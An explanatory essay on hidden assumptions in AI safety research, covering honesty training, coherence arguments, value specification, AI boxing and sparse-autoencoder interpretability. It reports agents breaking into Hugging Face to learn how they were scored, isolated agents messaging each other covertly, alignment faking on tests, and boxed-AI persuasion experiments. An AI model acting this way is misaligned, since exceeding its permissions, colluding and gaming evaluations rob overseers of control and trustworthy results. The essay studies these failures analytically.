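# Finding hidden assumptions in AI safety research agendas

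## What hidden assumptions are and how to judge a method for finding them

A hidden assumption is a premise that a plan or argument needs but does not state, often because its authors never noticed they were relying on it. Hidden assumptions are a particular problem in AI safety because researchers may spend years on an approach before anyone can test it on the AI systems they worry about. Most methods for finding hidden assumptions come from other fields, including military planning, psychology and anthropology.

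Much of AI safety concerns AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A research agenda is a programme of work together with the reasons for thinking it would make AI safer. Its hidden assumptions are the unstated claims needed to get from one reason to the next, and even a small example can have many of them.

### A small agenda and its premises

In a hypothetical research agenda, researchers collect many answers, pay people to label each one honest or dishonest, and train a language model (an AI system that produces text) on the honest ones. Once the model passes a test on new questions, its operators rely on it to be honest, including about things they can't check themselves, such as whether a long program it wrote contains a flaw.

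The agenda as written gives two reasons to expect success: people can supply the labels, and training on examples changes how a model answers. Both are safe enough. Getting from there to the last step takes a good deal more:

- The labellers can recognize honesty. An honest answer matches what the speaker believes, but labellers see only the answer, so in practice they would probably mark the answers that they themselves think true.
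- The model has something like beliefs, stable enough that an answer can match them or fail to.
- Training teaches the model to report what it believes, and not to write what a labeller would approve. The two rules give the same answers wherever the labeller is right.
- The test can tell those two rules apart.
- Whatever the model learned on questions that people can check carries over to questions they can't.
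- Later training, new tools or a very long conversation don't undo it.
- Somebody asks the right question. A perfectly honest model may never mention the flaw if nobody brings it up.

Researchers have examined the premise about the test. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a misaligned system may deliberately behave as its developers expect an aligned one to, in order to pass. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks.) *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more formally that if a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being evaluated, a finite number of interactions may fit several hypotheses about its underlying alignment. Behavioural tests still find violations and failures, but they can't by themselves show why a model behaved well.

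DeepMind's researchers hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could avoid the trap, since the algorithms behind honest and deceptive answers should differ. That difference is itself an assumption, and they judged interpretability to be very far from giving the confidence required. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar gap in the testing of AI systems already in use, where a measurement can be consistent and accurately reported but still not support the claim people draw from it, because nobody defined or checked the assumptions connecting the two.

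Only some unstated premises deserve this much attention. In assumption-based planning, a method from military strategy, an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force the agenda to change, and vulnerable if it could plausibly fail within the life of the agenda. The premises worth looking for are both, such as the premise that training teaches honesty and not approval-seeking. The premise that people can supply labels at all is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable. The premise that the labellers never make careless mistakes is very vulnerable, but its failure would matter little because training tolerates some noise.

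Even the definition of alignment leaves open what a user "intends," which might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that unless someone specifies the relevant intention in advance, almost any harmful result can be called "unintended" afterwards. Suppose the honest model truthfully answers a customer's question and so ruins its owner's negotiation. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on which kind of intention is meant, and the agenda doesn't specify one.

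### Why a field stops seeing its premises

An agenda's vocabulary can also hide assumptions. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, a 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, borrows an example from sociology in which researchers ask children to sort their play into three categories that the researchers chose beforehand, then take the tidy result as proof that the categories are real. Similarly, the labellers in the invented agenda have only two boxes to tick, so they can't report that "honest" was the wrong word for what the model did.

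Shared training hides assumptions in a similar way, even from careful and honest researchers. Ethnographers, who study a group by living or working among its members, have long known that they overlook what they have in common with the people they study. *Ethnographic strategies for making the familiar strange* (De Jong, Kamsteeg and Ybema, 2013) compares such researchers to fish trying to discover water. People who learned a subject from the same courses and the same dozen papers also overlook what they have in common. Selection makes this worse, because people who find a field's founding premises implausible usually work on something else, so those who remain to review each other's plans are mostly people who find the premises plausible.

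Failed experiments don't necessarily correct the error, because they don't identify the premise at fault. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge, so philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem. A hypothesis yields predictions only together with auxiliary premises, for instance about background conditions and how the instruments work. If H is the hypothesis, A is all the auxiliary premises together and O is the expected observation, the prediction has the form "if H and A, then O". When O fails to appear, we can conclude that H and A are not both true, but not whether to give up H or some premise in A.

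The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two classic cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the auxiliary premise that there were only seven planets. This led them to discover Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also strayed from its predicted path, they again kept the theory and proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it. Astronomers could not tell from the failed predictions alone whether Newton's theory or an auxiliary premise was wrong.

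Quine also observed that when a result conflicts with people's beliefs, they prefer to change as few beliefs as possible, and to pick the ones that matter least. A load-bearing premise is about as central as a belief can be, so people tend to blame it last. Suppose the honest model gives an answer that contradicts its own notes. Its developers can blame noisy labels, too few examples or a confusing question. Any of these explanations may be correct, but none requires them to question the assumption that labelled answers teach honesty.

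Evidence can still settle some questions. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that people who draw sweeping conclusions from the Duhem-Quine problem confuse a weak, almost trivial version of it with a much stronger one. In ordinary science, excuses become less believable as they pile up. *Disagreements about Alignment*, another post from 2022, starts from this point in arguing that agendas' foundations should be examined. It says physicists and engineers can neglect their underlying assumptions because a theory that predicts badly or a machine that breaks will expose them. The Conjecture post gives the Apollo programme as an example. Engines blew up, metal sheets warped in simulated space temperatures, and engineers kept testing and fixing until things stopped breaking. This process must have exposed many wrong premises without anyone having to think of them first.

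Alignment research gets less of this help. Its agendas are supposed to work on AI systems more capable than those available for testing, and a serious failure might not leave room for a second attempt. The problem is smaller than it was in 2022 because researchers can now experiment on far stronger systems, but success on a system that people can still correct is only indirect evidence about one they can't. When feedback is this slow or indirect, someone has to look for hidden assumptions deliberately.

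### Making the familiar strange

One way to find hidden assumptions is defamiliarization, which means making something taken for granted look strange so that people can examine it. The name comes from literary theory. Viktor Shklovsky coined the Russian word *ostranenie*, from the word for "strange", in a 1917 essay usually translated as "Art as Device". According to *Ostranenie* (Berlina, 2020), he started from an experience of the novelist Lev Tolstoy, who was dusting a room and could not remember whether he had already done the sofa, because he dusted out of habit and without awareness. Shklovsky thought that art should reverse this by making perception slower and harder.

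For example, Tolstoy describes flogging without using the word. He writes that people strip a lawbreaker, throw him to the floor and beat him with switches. He then asks why they don't prick the man with needles instead, which changes a detail but not the nature of the act. A reader who finds the needles barbaric and the switches normal has to explain the difference, and may find that it is only custom.

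Berlina traces earlier forms of the idea to Aristotle, the Romantics and natural philosophers who tried to see a fly as a marvel. Her proposal to define *ostranenie* as an effect on the reader, rather than a device in the text, is more useful for judging it as a method. By that standard, an odd description fails if it leaves its readers unmoved, however inventive it is.

Anthropologists took up the same technique. Horace Miner's *Body Ritual among the Nacirema* (1956) describes Americans as an unfamiliar people, the Nacirema ("American" backwards), who keep shrines in their houses and perform a daily rite with hog hairs and magical powders in the mouth. Once or twice a year they visit "holy-mouth-men" (dentists), who gouge holes in their teeth. The essay is very good at making readers notice habits. But Miner also remarks that the natives go back every year although their teeth continue to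 decay, which makes dentistry sound like a failed superstition, although it isn't one. Strange description can't separate sound premises from unsound ones, because it makes both look equally foolish.

De Jong and colleagues turned estrangement into six strategies for fieldwork, such as looking for mysteries and for behaviour that seems irrational. Their main case is de Jong's own six-year study of more than a hundred Moroccan-Dutch students at the college where she taught. She began by wanting to correct the bad press these students received, and this shaped what she saw. Her supervisors pressed her on it, and so did the students. One of them read a draft and told her she "should really be more critical". The strategies may have helped, but in this episode other people corrected her.

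*Making by Making Strange* (2005), by Bell, Blythe and Sengers, applied defamiliarization to the design of household technology. The computer scientist Philip Agre had already examined AI research in a comparable way. Bell and colleagues had noticed that kitchen prototypes from Microsoft, MIT and the appliance maker Sunbeam all helped users follow recipes, and that products of this kind never seemed to catch on. In the early nineteenth century, they found, American recipes gave only rough quantities, which cooks interpreted from a lifetime of experience. Exact instructions came later, with industrialization and a movement for scientific cooking. In light of this history, the assumption that cooks need step-by-step guidance reflects one period rather than cooking in general. Bell and colleagues call defamiliarization "explicitly not a scientific method", and note that other designers had invented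 the characters whose perspectives they adopted. They claim that it opens up alternatives, but deciding whether a premise found this way is false requires a different kind of evidence.

### Assumptions that everyone shares and assumptions in dispute

The Conjecture post lists six premises that scientists commonly rely on and that its author thinks alignment researchers carry over without noticing. They include the premises that the problem has bounds, that researchers can safely try again after a failure, and that they can study the system apart from its surroundings. The author criticizes researchers who never consider these premises, and readers can accept that criticism without agreeing that the premises fail.

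That complaint separates two situations that call for different tools. Some premises are in open dispute. *Disagreements about Alignment* singles out a dispute that divides the field, over how much experiments on today's systems reveal about more capable ones. Views range from thinking that success on weaker systems would be enough to thinking that it would tell researchers nothing, and most people fall somewhere in between. Each side can name the premise because the other side keeps attacking it. Other premises are shared by everyone, so no opponent points them out. In the invented agenda, two researchers might argue for months over whether the training data is large enough while both take for granted that a model has beliefs to report.

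Methods that start from a disagreement can therefore find only some hidden assumptions. Examples are adversarial collaboration, in which opponents run a joint study on terms both accept beforehand, and the search for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger question. Either may sharpen a dispute a great deal and still leave the assumptions both sides share unexamined. Defamiliarization and pre-mortems, in which a team supposes that its project has already failed and explains why, don't need a disagreement. Predictions recorded in advance are an intermediate case. If forecasters on every side miss in the same direction, the cause is probably something they all believed.

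Philosophers or security engineers may have long disputed a premise that no one in a laboratory questions, so bringing in an outsider can open it to dispute there. The Conjecture list shows the limits of searching for assumptions alone. Nearly every reason it gives for doubting the six premises relies on the idea that AI will reshape the world with great force and that people will be unable to interrupt it. The list states this idea openly but does not include it among the assumptions to examine.

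### Three questions to ask of any method

We can judge a method for finding hidden assumptions by whether it produces more candidate assumptions than people would have found without it, whether those assumptions are the ones that matter, and whether anyone then decides differently or does better.

A long list of candidate assumptions is easy to produce and easy to overvalue, because every plan rests on countless beliefs, down to arithmetic and the electricity supply. The number of candidates a method produces is informative only when compared with a baseline, such as what similar people list when simply told to think hard for the same length of time. It also matters whether the additional candidates include premises that the whole group shared, since those are the hardest to find by other means.

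An assumption matters, in the sense used here, only if it is both load-bearing and vulnerable. It is hard to show that a method finds such assumptions, because often the only check is what happened later, and long lists pass that check too easily. If a team writes down two hundred premises and the project fails, the premise responsible will probably be on the list. The remedy is to fix the target before the outcome is known, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* recommends for intentions. A team that ranks its premises in advance, and says what result would count against each, can later learn whether the ranking was any good.

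Evidence that a method changed decisions is the hardest to find. Participants may call an exercise eye-opening and then go back to the same plan. They may also change the plan for the worse, because a method that makes premises look doubtful will sometimes do this to true ones. The Conjecture post urges vigilance but grants that researchers gain little by taking on a harder problem than the one they face, and a team that abandons a sound premise may end up doing that. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing similar teams that did and did not use a method to see whose choices turned out better. For a research agenda that could take years, so studies more often use quicker measures, such as the number of reasons people list or how confident they feel afterwards. Those results are evidence about the quality of decisions only if the measures track it.

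## Early premises about how advanced AI would be built and behave

Before large language models, people who wrote about AI alignment had to imagine the systems they worried about. Much of their writing assumed that an advanced AI would act as an expected-utility maximizer, that human values would be hard to instill in a machine because they are hard to specify, and that developers would build powerful AI in isolation and could keep it cut off from the outside world. We call a premise refuted if events clearly contradicted it, narrowed if it turned out to hold only under conditions its supporters hadn't stated, and still disputed if informed people disagree about the evidence or about what the premise was.

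### Advanced AI as an expected-utility maximizer

An expected-utility maximizer assigns every possible outcome a number, its utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Some writers imagined programmers building such an agent directly. Coherence arguments gave a more general reason to expect one. They are meant to show that an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern will sometimes needlessly give up things it wants.

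*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a popular version of this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment research. It describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, this person pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They now have the same kind of slice and one cent less, and a hundred rounds would cost them a dollar. Refusing every trade would have left them with the same pizza and all their money. Decision theorists call a strategy like theirs dominated, because another strategy does strictly better.

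Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a scholar in 1955 who pays a dean a $20 bribe to swap a full professorship at $5,000 for an assistant professorship at $6,000. If the scholar also prefers a third contract to that one, and the original contract to the third, then after two more $20 bribes the scholar is back at the original contract and has lost $60.

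A consistent ranking stops the cycle, but according to coherence arguments, an agent needs more than that. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, a loss of three apples, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three. Sticking to one price would have prevented the loss. Once everything has a price in a common unit, an agent can also weigh gambles. If an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, a coin flip that pays an orange on heads and three plums on tails is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so Alice should give up an apple for it.

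Yudkowsky cautioned that the argument doesn't specify what an agent should want, and that it shows only that we can describe the agent's choices as if it had utilities, not that the agent stores them internally. He added that perfect coherence takes too much computation in complicated problems, but that an AI much smarter than people would presumably make no blunders people could spot, so it would look coherent to us. Many readers went further and reasoned that if advanced AI will look like an expected-utility maximizer, it will pursue goals in the world, and a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic.

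The alignment researcher Rohin Shah attacked that further step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy, meaning a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation. Let h be the history so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Every policy perfectly maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives an agent 1 point for each step on which it follows the policy and less for any other behaviour. This is true even of a robot that only twitches. Nobody can pump money out of the robot either, because it has no apparent preferences to exploit. Even someone who keeps paying to swap pizzas in a circle can count as a utility maximizer if we allow utilities over whole histories, since we can suppose that they enjoy doing so. The prediction that an advanced AI will look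 like an expected-utility maximizer therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

To conclude that coherent agents are dangerous, one must also assume that they care about how the world turns out, not only about the sequence of their own actions. This assumption is implicit in the examples, since someone ordering a pizza obviously cares which pizza arrives.

Shah's objection is narrower than its title might suggest. He agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, and he expected an agent with an explicitly programmed utility function to pursue goals most of the time. But he argued that these are facts about what people build, and that no theorem establishes them. A map of the field's main hypotheses from the following year left the question open.

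Katja Grace (2021) disagreed with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence still pushes agents toward pursuing goals. Another reply is that reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of its actions, so a strategy that wastes energy going in circles scores badly and training removes it. Shah's strange utility functions are possible in theory, but this kind of training would rarely produce them. This is a good reply, though it is based on how developers train AI, which is the kind of argument Shah said was needed.

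Language models at first seemed to count against the old picture, because their basic training teaches them to predict text and does not reward them for achieving results in the world. Jamie Bernardi, one of seventeen AI safety experts whom McLean (2024) interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, pointed out that the most advanced AI owed its abilities to vast amounts of training data and did not reason like an ideal utility maximizer. He thought that if such a system came to seek power, it might have learned to do so from people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since compared a language model to an actor or author who can simulate a huge range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. On this view, questions about what the assistant wants are largely questions about that character.

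The evidence for that view is suggestive but hard to interpret. Researchers trained a model on code with security flaws that no user had requested, and it then behaved maliciously somewhat more often in unrelated conversations. Supporters of the character view infer that the training strengthened a malicious character, since such a character would write that code. Sceptics answer that careless programmers write most insecure code, so supporters could also have counted a harmless model as confirmation. Supporters reply that only the increase in malicious behaviour over the original model matters. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether later training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and agency separate from the characters.

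Agents trained with a lot of reinforcement learning look more like the early picture of advanced AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluators were scoring them. This behaviour is goal-directed by any ordinary standard, but it can't confirm that the agents maximize expected utility, because Shah's construction makes any behaviour consistent with that claim.

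This premise has narrowed. Shah showed, with a thought experiment about an absurd robot and no new data, that coherence alone doesn't make an AI pursue goals. Training that rewards results can, though, and developers now do a great deal of it. Nobody yet knows whether the resulting agents have one stable set of goals, as the early writing usually supposed.

### Human values as too complex to specify

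Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) contains the best-known illustration of this premise. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump, a machine that makes whatever result you specify more likely. The machine doesn't understand English, so you identify her with a photograph and ask it to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each fix still allows other terrible outcomes, because the wish omits almost everything you care about, from her health and peace of mind to the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

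Nate Soares of MIRI used a gentler example in a 2017 talk, taken from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) compared such passages with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Barnett granted that MIRI's researchers had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and had always considered making it care about them a separate problem. His claim concerned an intermediate problem, giving people a function they could consult that told good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. An AI's private understanding of human values would not be enough, because the AI might lie or say nothing. GPT-4 came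 close to providing such a function, since anyone could describe an outcome and get a sensible answer. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy, but GPT-4, a commercial product, did a passable job of it. Barnett concluded that MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

Yudkowsky rejected this reading in the discussion under Barnett's post. He wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of values matters because somebody has to get them into the system's preferences using methods that are already unreliable, and a complicated target makes that more dangerous than a simple one would. In a note he added to the old essay in 2024, he wrote that its example isn't about an AI and that its point concerns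 what a superintelligence would have to want.

Part of the argument that followed was about whether language models reduce how much a designer has to specify. Barnett's side suggested that a designer no longer has to write out all of human morality, because a few lines of code can tell the system to ask a language model what is good. An opponent answered that "ring a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short, and no one thinks it solves alignment. As others pointed out, the comparison isn't quite fair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system making it. But this doesn't answer the opponent's main point, that having a good adviser doesn't explain why the system would follow the advice.

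Defenders of Yudkowsky also argued that an AI should acquire accurate knowledge more easily than good motivation. False beliefs about chemistry or psychology lead to bad predictions, and the faulty reasoning behind them tends to cause errors elsewhere, so training has many chances to correct it. Indifference to human welfare, however, doesn't make an AI worse at subjects like astrophysics. One critic replied that developers choose what training rewards, so if half the examples reward treating people well, bad preferences will reduce the system's reward as much as false beliefs do.

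The rejoinder gave the example of an AI that developers train to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that producing diamonds will help. It acts like an AI that wants diamonds, so training would reward both equally. The invented honesty agenda had the same problem with its labellers. The critic answered that more detailed feedback would expose more of the differences, which is reasonable for behaviour that people can check.

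The dispute rested on an assumption about timing that neither side had emphasized before. In the old thought experiments, no machine could understand an English sentence about values until it was already dangerously capable, so there was no point in planning to use such a machine as a tool. The Outcome Pump, for example, can't take instructions in words. Barnett suspected that this expectation explained much of the old pessimism about specifying objectives. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted GPT-4's level of language ability so early, but he denied that they had ever considered language understanding a major part of the alignment problem. His admission seems more useful than the argument over who said what, because it identifies a premise that failed and raises the practical question of how early language understanding would make a superintelligence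 safer. Bensinger's side did ask that question, and one suggestion was to make AI systems reason in text that people can read.

The version of the premise that casts AI as a literal-minded genie describes today's models poorly. Alex Turner, another of the experts McLean interviewed, noted that a language model can write a small program much as the user had in mind from a few words, without a page of conditions. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face could very probably have said, if asked, that their operators didn't want them to do it. As Yudkowsky insisted, a system can know what people want without acting on it. Researchers still dispute whether easy access to human judgement makes it much easier to get a system to act on what people want, and they also dispute what MIRI claimed in the past.

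This premise became visible when a new technology appeared and a critic reread old essays in light of it. The discussion that followed went badly. Even when two sides disagree openly, they can spend most of their effort on whether they disagree about the same thing. A year later, Barnett agreed with a reader that his post was important but not well executed, and he thought his careless wording had contributed to people misreading it.

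### Powerful AI developed in isolation

Writers seldom stated the isolation premise explicitly. They usually built it into a scenario in which a small team writes a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that improves itself until it surpasses its makers, and must then decide whether to let it out. Replying to critics, Soares wrote that one possible reason to think humanity would be foreign to an AI was that the AI might be a mathematically simple seed with very little exposure to people. He agreed that this reason fails for language models, and added that he didn't particularly remember anyone relying on it.

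Others did discuss confining the finished system. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers develop AI inside simulated worlds and study it from outside before deciding whether to release it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examined "boxing", or restricting an AI's contact with the world, as one of several control methods and found serious weaknesses in it.

This premise has two parts, which drew different critics. Yudkowsky had doubted as early as 2002 that a box could contain an AI. He played a boxed AI in text conversations, and the first two people who tried to keep him in agreed to let him out. The results are striking but weak as evidence, since he kept the conversations secret and chose when to play. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the other part in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He expected AI to come from many projects that traded and shared improvements,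 and thought it unlikely that one small team would race ahead of the world. Eric Drexler later described advanced AI as a collection of services, also without a single mind in a sealed room.

Events turned out much closer to Hanson's side of that dispute, at least on isolation. Developers trained language models on text from across the internet, so the systems had learned from a great deal of human writing before companies released them as products. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and within weeks hobbyists had AutoGPT, a program that let the model set its own tasks and browse the web. Meta and other companies published their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware could run and alter a copy. No one can isolate such a model again, because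 its developer no longer controls the copies.

Bernardi told McLean that OpenAI's habit of releasing models widely might have been good on balance, because it gave the world experience with AI and prompted a surge of interest among policymakers. McLean's interviewees disagreed about whether the main danger came from company models or from openly published ones. Their disagreement was about systems already in wide use and had little to do with the older question of whether to release AI systems at all.

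The isolation premise is refuted as a forecast of how powerful AI would be developed and used. The part about containment is still relevant, because every leading model spends time inside a company before the public can use it, and evaluators still try to test dangerous abilities in closed environments. The Hugging Face break-in also shows that containment can fail without an AI persuading a human gatekeeper. METR found that some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized board.

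Researchers have responded by expecting less from containment. Ryan Greenblatt, in the same interviews, wanted developers to check whether their AI systems could get around the safeguards on them, and then to build better safeguards. This approach assumes that the system is already in use and may try to do harm, so it doesn't depend on keeping the system sealed off. Even switching such a system off takes planning. Ben Cottier described research on off-switches as far from trivial, because engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts and other failures.

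The premise that advanced AI would be kept isolated was load-bearing, because an agenda that relied on it would have had to change most of its later steps if it failed. It was also vulnerable, as Hanson had said years earlier. But most people noticed it without any special method, because a series of commercial decisions let hundreds of millions of people talk to the systems that were meant to be isolated.

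### Reading old texts with hindsight

All three premises look more obviously doubtful now than when people wrote them down, but some of that is an illusion, because the meaning of an old text can shift in the memory of both its author and its readers. One reader of Barnett's post observed that someone who read Yudkowsky's early essays in 2024 may know what they said better than someone who read them in 2008 and has relied on memory since. The same reader reasonably refused to accept Yudkowsky's later note as the last word on his own parable, but critics' memories deserve the same suspicion. It is safer to quote the original text and ask what it ruled out at the time. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* rules out a short, safe wish to a machine that doesn't share our values, but it doesn't predict when a machine would understand English.

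Critics can also easily blame researchers for ignoring evidence that didn't yet exist. Nine of the seventeen experts McLean interviewed complained that the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work, saying that its researchers did most of it when there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought experiments were the better choice by the time of the interviews but had looked much less promising three or four years earlier. The criticism in the interviews is one-sided because nobody from MIRI took part, as the people McLean approached there weren't available.

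The success of language models does not show that the premises which replaced the old ones are sound. Daniel Filan reminded McLean that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Expectations later shifted to language models. Filan guessed that general AI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo.

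## The assumption that sparse autoencoders find a model's real concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into parts that people can try to name. In 2023 and 2024 it became one of the most popular tools in interpretability research. Many researchers hoped that these parts were the concepts the model itself uses, and that reading them would help make AI safer. Researchers could test this assumption on existing models, unlike the early premises about advanced AI, which concerned systems that didn't exist yet. The most revealing tests compared SAEs with a much simpler tool, and the main ones appeared only in 2025.

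### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible activations and using only a few directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions.

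Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, which records how active each of the SAE's features is. Most entries are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few active features:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and z determines how much of each direction to add. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a great many activations:

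L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the feature activations, which penalizes the use of features. Some newer designs replace this penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features. TopK, for example, keeps only the k most active.

For example, take an activation of two numbers, x = (3, 4), and an SAE with three features whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder's weights for the third feature are also (0.6, 0.8) and its constant is −0.2, that feature's activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 = 4.8. Suppose the other two are negative before ReLU, which sets them to zero. The decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), and the squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.04 + 0.48 = 0.52. Using 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second would have rebuilt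 x perfectly, but the loss would have been higher, at 0.1 × 7 = 0.70.

To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to do so. Suppose one feature responds to French, another to law and a third to French legal documents. All three are easy to understand, but training favours the third for French legal documents because it can activate alone in place of the other two. The training objective doesn't measure whether the model itself was using one concept or two.

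### From readable features to safety

Early SAEs found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small models, and in May 2024 Anthropic reported that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Because nobody had a list of the model's true concepts to check against, researchers judged an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt activations, how few features it needed, and how easily people or other models could describe those features.

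The case for using SAEs in safety work was roughly that the features make sense and rebuild the activations well, so they are the model's concepts. Anyone who can read them can therefore catch a model that is deceiving people or helping with something harmful. Both inferences rest on assumptions that may be false. The model may not have a tidy set of concepts. If it does, the sparsity penalty may lead the SAE to learn combinations of those concepts instead, as in the French legal example. Even a fairly accurate feature may be less useful for catching harm than a tool built for that purpose.

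The obvious tool of that kind is a linear probe. To detect harmful requests, researchers collect activations from requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 for the harmful ones and close to 0 for the rest. This is ordinary logistic regression, which takes very little computing power. It needs labels, though, so somebody has to know in advance what to look for. An SAE doesn't, and that is much of its appeal.

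### Casper's criticism

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper pointed out the missing comparison in May 2024. He had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, and he scored the Claude 3 Sonnet paper against them in *EIS XIII* (2024). By his count, the paper did three of the ten things he had predicted, and it did not use SAEs to find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. Casper called the experiments brilliant but complained of cherry-picked examples, and began to wonder whether the work was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety research.

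This didn't settle the matter, mainly because Casper had shown that a comparison was missing, and nobody yet knew its result. He said that SAE research was not misguided, and he cited another group's work as a sign that it could be useful. The paper's score of −0.74 under his rule is also less damning than it sounds, because it means three successes where his stated probabilities implied 3.74.

One reader answered that finding out whether the method worked on large models was important in itself, and that outsiders couldn't run that experiment. Casper agreed that fair comparisons would be difficult, since an SAE takes a lot of computing up front. Much of the remaining discussion was about hype, including whether Anthropic was to blame when an investment firm told governments that the problem of understanding AI models had been solved. Later that year Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope,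 a large collection of trained SAEs for its open Gemma models, which let outsiders run many of the comparisons themselves.

### Detecting harmful intent

DeepMind's interpretability team ran one of the most influential tests, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025. They had put a lot of effort into SAEs without knowing how well the method worked. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious safety tasks, the method should already make something new possible. This is also an assumption, but they stated it openly and could test it.

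The team trained detectors to identify users with harmful intentions from the activations of a Gemma chat model. Some of the 4,046 training examples were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The hardest test used 3,850 examples from different datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that were new to the detectors.

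Smith and colleagues found that an ordinary linear probe did better on the unfamiliar examples than a probe restricted to a few SAE features. They had expected the linear probe to do worse because it would pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. A combination of about twenty features did, but it scored distinctly lower than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

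The SAEs also lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score on unfamiliar examples fell by 0.04 to 0.05. This drop is small, but it is at least thirty times the drop on the training data.

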